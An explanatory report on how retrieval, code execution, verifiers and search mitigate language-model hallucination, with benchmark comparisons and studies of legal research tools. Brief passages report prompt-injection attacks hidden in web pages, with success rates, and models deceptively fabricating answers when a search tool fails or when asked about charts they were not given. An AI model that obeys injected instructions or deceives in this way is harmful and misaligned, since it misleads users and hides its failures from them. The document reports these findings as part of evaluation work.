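# Working around the weaknesses of language models with search, code, checkers and repeated attempts

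## What the skeptics predicted and what engineers added to the models

A large language model is a neural network, a program governed by billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A surrounding program picks one, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes.

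In this report, "the model alone" means a trained model answering through that loop, with no search, code execution or outside checker. Most products wrap the model in more software. The harness is the ordinary program that calls the model, runs the searches and calculations it requests, and returns the results. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code is a harness. The model, harness, tools and checkers together make up the system.

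The psychologist Gary Marcus and other skeptics have argued for years that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, has limits that more data and bigger networks will not remove. The systems have kept improving, but much of the gain has come from tools added to the models, such as search, code and checkers. Whether this counts against the skeptics depends on what they predicted and what the engineers added.

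### Why models invent facts and lose the thread

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and instructed it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

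Their explanation starts from an easier task, sorting a set of statements of which half are true and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do this if a statement counts as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least twice the rate at which it sorts statements wrongly, minus two correction terms. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can sort them only if they appeared in its training text. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about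 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

The theorem does not cover every possible system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that hallucination survives later training because of how developers grade models. A test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for declining to answer or admitting ignorance rewards guessing, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

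*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates hallucinations that get facts about the world wrong from faithfulness errors, hallucinations in which the answer departs from the text or instructions the user supplied. Giving the model a document may fix the factual errors but leave the faithfulness errors, because the model can still misreport the document.

Long tasks are also difficult because errors accumulate. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that solutions that went wrong soon became unrecoverable, since models at the time had no mechanism for correcting their own errors. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and no mistake is repaired, all t steps succeed with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to find the task length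 at which the probability of success falls to one half, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p). That length is about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 percent, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show on a test of short questions, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

Real models do not quite follow the formula. Sinha and colleagues gave them a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers, then asked for a running total as the words arrived one at a time. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first word but fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. Accuracy on each step also declined as the task went on, and it declined further when the researchers planted errors in the earlier turns. Larger models had the same problem. Thinking models, which write out long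 working before they answer, largely avoided it, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one turn. The 2021 diagnosis therefore fits newer models less well, and in this case the improvement came without search, code or any other tool.

### Four additions

*Retrieval* means finding documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. If someone asks when the corner pharmacy closes on Sunday, the harness searches for the pharmacy's page and pastes it above the question, and the model finds the hours there. Answering from training alone is called closed-book. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages, used neural networks to turn passages and questions into lists of numbers, and fetched the passages whose numbers best matched the question's. A text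 generator then used those passages to write the answer. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system gave the reference answer 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent for the best closed-book model, which was more than twenty times the size of the generator. The generator also used what it had learned in training, since the system was right in 11.8 percent of cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

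In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to issue commands to a text-only browser (search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage) and to write its answer from the passages it quoted. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time.

With *code execution*, a model writes a program to do a calculation instead of working it out in prose. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) introduced program-aided prompting. In one problem, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 back from a grocery store. To find how many are left, the model writes a short Python program, and the interpreter runs it. On grade-school problems, this method raised the same model's score from 65.6 to 72.0 percent. When the researchers substituted large numbers, the score fell to 23 percent with prose reasoning but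 only to 61 percent with programs.

The bakery problem also shows a weakness of handing the calculation to a program. In the prose answer that Gao and colleagues print, the model computes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the model should have added the 6 returned loaves instead of subtracting them, which gives 74. A program with the same minus sign would also print 62. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) states that execution is deterministic but does not catch errors made in translating the problem into code.

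In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to decide when to use a tool. They had the model insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools into ordinary text. They ran the calls, kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls included. The resulting model had 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) and beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at completing factual statements. It used a separate question-answering system for almost all of them.

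An *external verifier* is a program outside the model that decides whether an output is correct. It can be written only when someone can specify exactly what "correct" means. For example, a few lines of code can check every row, column and box of a completed sudoku, however it was solved. Polu and Sutskever (2020) describe an early use of a verifier in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*. Their model proposed steps in a formal proof, and a checker rejected every step that broke the rules, so a bad proposal only wasted computing time.

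*Test-time search* means producing many candidate answers after training is over and selecting or refining the best. For a crossword clue, a harness might ask for fifty words and keep those with seven letters and an R in third place. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each word problem and returned the one that a second neural network scored highest, which helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. Beyond 400 candidates, however, performance began to fall. They suspected that a longer search turns up more wrong solutions that fool the scorer. Their scorer was itself a trained network, and its errors mark the difference between a learned judge and an external verifier in the strict sense. (The same team had already wired in a calculator, a year before program-aided prompting.)

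### What Marcus wrote

Marcus published his best-known critique, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), before any of these systems existed. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten limits, including its need for large amounts of data, weak transfer to new situations and answers that users cannot fully trust. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". He focused mainly on systems that classify images, sounds or text, and excluded generative models from the article's scope.

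The list rested on one argument about generalization. In 1997, Marcus trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers. The networks got some unseen even numbers right but every odd number wrong, answering 14 when given 15. A symbolic program does not fail this way, because a rule like f(x) = x applies to any x. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* therefore argues that deep learning should be "one tool among many" and that "the right move today may be" to combine it with symbolic systems. The abstract states more firmly that other techniques "must" supplement deep learning if the field is to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with human-like flexibility.

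Four years later, Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) left the hedge out of its title, but its body was more careful. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and were "perhaps" close to diminishing returns. He thought that scaling laws, the observed regularities by which larger models trained on more data predict text better, might not hold forever. He hedged much less about symbols: "To think that we can simply abandon symbol-manipulation is to suspend disbelief." He also wrote, without qualification, that deep learning would turn out to be only a tiny part of what trustworthy AI needs.

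Marcus cited a Google paper, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), for the conclusion that bigger models become more fluent but no more trustworthy. *LaMDA* reported that increasing size alone improved factual grounding, but less than it improved conversational quality. It also reported that further training and access to a search system, a translator and a calculator improved grounding significantly. The paper fits a complaint about scaling, but it is also an early example of added parts improving a model.

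Later in 2022, Marcus denied that he expected progress to end. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), he wrote that deep learning "on its own is the wrong tool for certain jobs", such as reasoning. He also defined a hybrid broadly, as any system that uses both symbols and neural networks. Tool-using systems fit that definition, and he has since claimed them as vindication.

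### Three claims that come apart

Arguments about these texts tend to merge three separate claims. The stall forecast is that progress from deep learning will soon slow sharply or stop. The defect claim is that particular faults, such as hallucination or unreliable arithmetic, will persist in neural networks. The remedy claim is that the way forward is to add symbolic parts (explicit rules, programs or logic).

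*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a "neuro-symbolic" product from AI21 Labs, a company that sold language models. The product routed questions to a language model, a calculator or a database. In the published tests the paper cites, GPT-3 had solved every two-digit addition but only a quarter of four-digit ones. AI21's system, which passed the numbers to a calculator, was right on additions of up to nine digits. Karpas and colleagues did not predict that language models would stall. They expected the models to improve, though never to match the robustness of a 1970s pocket calculator, and called them an essential backbone of any future AI system.

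The claim that models have a defect can be wrong about one fault and right about another. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one, without any symbolic component. Even where the defect has gone, the remedy can be good engineering. A calculator may still be worth attaching to a model that can do sums, because it is faster and uses less computation.

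A defect that skeptics identified may be real but have a different remedy from the one they proposed. Kalai and colleagues want to reduce guessing by changing how tests score it, which adds no rules or logic to the models. Retrieval is harder to classify. Lewis and colleagues called their system a hybrid because it joined a network's memory to a store of text, but it used neural networks to find passages. Progress could also stall from a shortage of money or data while every known defect was still shrinking.

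The claim about the remedy also has a weaker form, that symbolic parts are useful, and a stronger one, that they are necessary. Gao and colleagues showed that an interpreter was useful to a 2022 model. The "must" of 2018 implies the stronger claim, which requires some reason to think that no model alone will ever do the same job as reliably.

To tell which claim a system supports, we need to know what the model does alone, what the added part does, and which failures remain. In the bakery problem, the model turns the story into a calculation and the interpreter carries it out, but the answer is still wrong if the model misreads the sentence about six returned loaves.

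## Factual questions answered from memory and with web search

ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, but many programs that call the same models directly do not use it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing and safety document released with the model. The same model therefore answers some factual questions from memory and others with web access, so researchers can compare the two.

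### From the question to the answer

Suppose a user asks who coaches her local football club. The harness has included a description of a search tool in the model's input, so the model can either answer or request a search. It chooses between them by predicting tokens. If its training text strongly linked the club to last season's coach, it may give that name without searching.

If the model asks for a search, it writes a query, which the harness sends to a search engine. Several clubs are called Rovers, for example, so the query "Rovers head coach" without the town's name may return pages about the wrong club. The model can then give a wrong answer even if it reads those pages correctly.

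The harness returns a list of titles and extracts, and the model may open a page or two and then has to judge what it reads. An article from March may name a coach who left in June, or the page may be wrong. Someone may also have hidden instructions for AI models in the page, an attack known as prompt injection. A model that never opens a web page does not run this risk. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for testing AI security, ran 1,810 such attacks on models that were writing code, operating a computer or using other tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated 27.0 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5 percent chance against the newer GPT-6 Astra.

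Last, the model writes its answer. If the club's page names a head coach and an assistant but gives no dates, the model may swap the two names, or add that the coach arrived in 2024 because sentences about coaches usually contain a year. These are faithfulness errors, and a link to the club's page beside the sentence makes them harder to spot. Legal research products that retrieve cases before answering have the same weakness.

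A model can correct some of these mistakes by searching again. For example, if the first results are about a club in another town, it can add the right town to the search. It can't do this if it relied on a false memory and never searched.

### The same prompts with browsing on and off

OpenAI gave several models the same prompts with and without the browsing tool. The prompts came from two public collections. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or about particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's earlier thinking model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer. Other copies of o3 with a browser then checked the claims in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure.

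The table gives the percentage of claims that were wrong in OpenAI's published results with browsing off and on. It matches rates to models by the order of the charts' legends. That order agrees with OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking, a thinking model in the GPT-5 family, made over five times fewer errors than o3 in both settings.

| Model | Concepts: off | Concepts: on | Objects: off | Objects: on | Biographies: off | Biographies: on |
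|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 37.7 | 5.1 |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed about three quarters of o3's errors. Biographies contain many birth dates, schools and appointments, the kind of arbitrary facts that Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get wrong from memory. Browsing helped much less with broad concepts, where the nano model's error rate stayed the same and o4-mini's rose slightly, though the rise may be noise.

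The table also shows that gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing on all three sets of prompts, so switching to the newer model removed more errors than giving o3 web access. Browsing reduced gpt-5-thinking's errors further.

These results call for caution. The answers are long and their content is up to the model, so with browsing on it may make different claims as well as more accurate ones. The error rate doesn't count facts the model left out. o3 also graded the answers, including its own.

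The models made more errors on ordinary users' questions than on these collections. OpenAI also tested prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, and found that 4.5 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7 percent of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8 percent of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0 percent of o3's. Gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7, so the newer model's lower error rate did not come from writing much less. A language model with web access again graded the responses. People who checked its verdicts agreed with 75 percent of them, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, the results suggested that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

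A year later, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI reported that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. The comparison does not separate answers given from memory from those found with search.

### Separate scores for memory, search and reading

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, took a different approach. Their team at Google built separate tests for separate abilities. The closed-book test has 2,104 short factual questions. In the search test the model must use a search tool, and in the grounding test it writes a long answer that has to stay within a document it has received. (A further test uses images.) These are the scores of six of the fifteen models, as percentages:

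| Model | Closed-book | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

The gap between the columns, which is 52 points for GPT-5 mini, mixes the effect of searching with the difficulty of the questions, because the two tests use different questions. For the closed-book test, Cheng and colleagues picked the least common topics among those that many users ask about, then kept only questions that were difficult for a group of openly available models. OpenAI's comparison does not have this mismatch in questions, because the prompts stayed the same.

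Comparisons within a column are safer, and the order of the models changes from one column to the next. GPT-5 mini was 47 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory but 4 points ahead in the search test. Knowing many facts and being good at finding them seem to be different abilities, and a small model can be good at finding facts without knowing many. This helps anyone who wants to run a cheap model with a search engine.

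The grounding scores measure the last step, in which the model turns text into an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the fifteen models, but about a quarter of its answers still failed. The model o3 scored 74.8 percent on the search test and only 36.2 percent on the grounding test. A long answer based on a document gives a model much more room to add material of its own than a short answer to a factual question does.

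The closed-book column shows that Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6 percent of the questions correctly, but not how many of the others it answered wrongly and how many it declined to answer.

### Counting wrong guesses

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a company that compares AI models, counts the two separately. It covers business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. The 3,000 questions are private, the answers are free text and the models have no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's account of its methods. A response can be correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted, and the hallucination rate is

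incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

Because this formula excludes correct answers, the rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer on the questions it failed to get right, not the share of all its answers that were wrong.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 68 percent, so it fails to get 32 of every 100 questions right. A hallucination rate of 70 percent would mean that it answers about 22 of those 32 wrongly and declines or only partly answers the other 10. The published net score supports this figure. Artificial Analysis calculates that score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Fable's net score is 46, so it answers 68 − 46 = 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Dividing 22 by 32 gives 69 percent, and rounding in the published figures could move that by a few points either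 way.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4 percent, the lowest on the test. It therefore gives wrong answers to fewer than 4 questions in 100, without a search engine, database or checker. This suggests that a model alone can mostly avoid inventing facts, at least on short factual questions, and counts against the view that a neural network will keep inventing them until something outside it catches the errors.

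Argon still fails to give a fully correct answer to more than half of the questions, though it usually avoids stating a falsehood in those cases. Its net score is no higher than Fable's 46, so its accuracy cannot be much above 48 percent.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. That works out to about 59 percent of questions answered correctly and fewer than 5 percent answered incorrectly. Per hundred questions, it gets about 9 fewer right than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong.

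Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. On the first version of the test, in September 2026, Argon had an accuracy of 50 percent and a hallucination rate of 15 percent, while GPT-6 Astra had 63 percent and 51 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon therefore got about 7 or 8 questions in 100 wrong and Astra about 19, and their net scores were 42 and 43. Someone writing quiz questions who will check each answer anyway might prefer Astra, while a pharmacist checking a dose would have good reason to prefer Argon. Argon's accuracy was also 5 points below that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so it may have held back some correct answers out of caution, although the two models differ in other ways.

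Argon's figures of 15 percent and 4 percent come from different sets of questions, so they do not show an improvement. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected other ambiguous or wrong questions.

Recall is still a relative weakness of the best models. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a difficult exam, without tools. Half of the exam tests knowledge and half tests reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 percent on the reasoning half, but on the knowledge half Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 58 percent and GPT-6 Astra only 50 percent.

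### Why a model guesses, and what abstention leaves undone

Penalizing wrong answers could remove the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. Without a penalty, a model with probability p of being right gains p points on average by guessing. If each wrong answer loses a point, as in the Omniscience net score, the average gain becomes p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only if the model is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of three points, the average gain becomes 4p − 3, which is positive only if the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. Test designers can therefore set how confident a model should be before answering by choosing the penalty.

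Kalai and colleagues use OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, to illustrate the problem. The models answered without searching the web.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy because it answered two more questions per hundred correctly, but it also answered 49 more per hundred incorrectly.

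OpenAI's "hallucination rate" for SimpleQA is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, so it is not comparable with Artificial Analysis's Omniscience rate. The larger gpt-5-thinking answered 55 percent of the questions correctly and 40 percent wrongly, which makes its rate 40 percent by OpenAI's definition. The Omniscience formula would give 89 percent for the same answers.

Some evidence suggests that changing the reward changes the behavior. While training gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI gave it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. When OpenAI then asked it about charts without providing them, graders classed 9 percent of its responses as deceptive, compared with 87 percent of o3's. This fits what Kalai and colleagues propose, although the two models also differ in other ways. The difference between them was smaller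 on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that lack necessary details or have no answer, where gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53 percent of the cases where it should have, and o3 in 44 percent.

Kalai and colleagues think that a few extra tests of honesty will do little while the main leaderboards reward lucky guesses. At least one leaderboard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now gives credit for avoiding hallucination. It combines nine tests, and accuracy on Omniscience counts for 10 percent of the total score and avoiding hallucination for another 5 percent. Under those weights, Gemini 4 Carbon would earn about 10 of the 15 available points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8, even though Fable gets more questions right.

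A model that abstains avoids making a false statement, but a user who asked who coaches Rovers still doesn't have an answer. Abstention also doesn't remove the errors that a model makes with confidence. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and still answered 26% incorrectly, which is more than half of those it attempted. To abstain when it should, a model has to judge its own knowledge, and more knowledge can make that harder. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can simply say that it doesn't know, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

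A model must also recognize its uncertainty before it searches, because if it is sure of the wrong name for the coach, it has no reason to look it up. Search can supply facts that a model would otherwise leave out by abstaining, but not when the information is unavailable or the question is ambiguous. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect accuracy to stay below 100 percent however well models search, though they deny that hallucinations are inevitable.

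### When the search tool is broken

Sometimes a model tries to search but the tool does not work. The model can then report the failure or write an answer that looks as if it came from the web. OpenAI's earlier models often made things up in this situation. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI tested models on tasks that required a tool, such as a web browser, when the tool was unreliable. It classed 61 percent of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11 percent of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar tasks, with tools disabled or set to return error codes, so the test was close to its training.

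In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simpler test for GPT-6 Astra. The model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message does not acknowledge this. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. This is a large improvement, but the ratio does not show how common the failure is, since it would be the same for rates of 50 and 5 percent as for 1 and 0.1 percent. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage this sort of deception, so the result describes the models more than ChatGPT.

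The test measures whether the model discloses that its search failed, not whether its answer is true, so a model that remembers the right coach does badly if it leaves out the failure, and one that admits the failure passes even if it then guesses the wrong name. The admission at least lets the user treat the answer as a guess. The harness could provide part of this warning itself. It receives an error code when a search fails, so a few lines of code could display "search failed" next to the answer, whatever the model writes.

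## Legal research products built on retrieval

Lawyers have to back what they write with cases and statutes, and most American lawyers look these up in databases sold by LexisNexis or by Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. In late 2023 and early 2024, both companies added chatbots that search the databases and write answers from what they find. The chatbots search legal materials that the companies have collected rather than arbitrary web pages, which removes one of the risks of web search.

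LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, told customers that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts", according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in a web journal on legal research. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LawSites, a news site on legal technology, later printed the remark in context. He had been talking about made-up case names and statutes, and an answer can be wrong without containing either.

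### The Stanford test of 2024

For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before collecting any answers, so that they could not choose questions because the products had answered them badly. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

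The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 in March and April 2024, and to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in late May. GPT-4 answered without access to outside documents. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4 percent.

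An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source for a key claim that the source did not support. Correct answers with valid sources counted as accurate. Correct answers that cited nothing for their key claims counted as incomplete, as did refusals.

| Product (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | over 1 in 6 |
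| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three products, so retrieval probably helped. But Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it answered so few questions. It searches a library of practice guides, not cases. Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's contained a hallucination, compared with 44 percent of Westlaw's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

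Westlaw's product appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing it with GPT-4 alone is the closest the study comes to testing one model with and without a database. The comparison is still rough, partly because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discouraged it from abstaining. They also counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it contained one false statement, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

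### Citations that exist and citations that support the claim

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a case from a federal court in Virginia and gave a genuine citation, but another judge wrote the opinion, and hardly anyone has cited it. The citation fits LexisNexis's advertisement in the narrow sense that it leads to a real document, but it doesn't support the answer.

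Software can check whether a citation exists by looking it up, and LexisNexis does something like this. Its chief product officer told LawSites that a citation appears without a link when the company cannot validate it. Someone has to read the case and find out how later courts treated it to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

Sometimes the search brings back the wrong documents. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that looks similar. Given a bar exam question about whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the underlying issue was negligence. Finding the right sources would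 have required doing part of the legal analysis before searching.

Other answers cite a document that fits the topic but rely on law that is no longer valid. Lexis+ AI wrote that courts judge abortion laws by the "undue burden" test and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that still stands. The test comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an older case that *Reynolds* describes. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. A lawyer who clicks the link will find the test discussed there, so the wrong answer looks correct.

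Even with the right case in its input, a model can get the holding, the point of law the court decided, wrong. Westlaw's product wrote that the Supreme Court in *Robers v. United States* had treated collateral as a return of part of a fraudulent loan, when the Court had held the opposite. In another answer, it wrote that a court had recognized players' rights in what they created in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck that law down.

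The products list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare these with the answers to judge what had gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20 percent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 percent of Westlaw's, and some hallucinations had several causes. Lexis+ AI would therefore have gained more from better search, and Westlaw from better reasoning. Few hallucinations came from agreeing with a user's mistake. For example, when the researchers asked for a case in which mere negligence by the government had violated someone's right to due process, Lexis+ AI explained that negligence is not enough and cited supporting cases.

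One kind of error may come from the harness. Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the text first, then added citations and left out any that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the check removed the citation but left the false statement, making the error harder to catch.

### The objections and the retest

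The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. It compared LexisNexis's general research tool with Ask Practical Law AI, and Thomson Reuters objected that nobody should use Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes. The objection had merit. One of the study's examples asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. She did not dissent, but Ask Practical Law AI's answer assumed that she had and added false details. When Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to the Westlaw tool, its answer corrected the mistake.

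Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawSites that they had asked for the Westlaw tool three times without receiving it. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the retest produced the Westlaw figures in the table. The company was right that this product suited the questions better, since it was accurate more than twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

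LexisNexis objected that the researchers defined hallucination more broadly than it did, and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the tests. Both companies said their internal tests had found lower hallucination rates. A legal blog that LLRX quotes complained that neither company had published its data.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and they do not present their rates as typical of lawyers' daily work. A few dozen clear failures are enough to refute that claim. A more serious limitation is that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August, so its percentages can't be used to judge what either company sells now.

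### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by the testing company Vals AI, compared how three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI answered 200 questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The specialist products averaged 80 percent for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, which searches the open web, but they scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. Overall, the four AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent, and the lawyers scored 69 percent.

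Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round chose not to take part. Vals AI's report therefore cannot show whether Westlaw or LexisNexis had improved, and the makers of weaker products could stay out of it.

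Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests models instead of products. Every model works in the same harness, with tools for searching court decisions and the web and for reading the results. Lawyers listed what a correct answer to each question must contain, about nine items on average. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score. It earned 90.58 percent of the available points but covered every item on only 55.29 percent of the questions.

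The models did worst on questions that involved reconciling different courts, jurisdictions or sets of rules. Across all the models, 20.7 percent of answers to these questions were complete, compared with 28.4 percent overall. The figure was 27.3 percent for questions about whether a rule was still good law, so the kind of mistake that Lexis+ AI made with *Casey* no longer stands out as a weakness. More searching did not help much. Claude Fable 5 made about 40 tool calls per question and GPT-5.6 Sol about 173, but their scores were within two points of each other.

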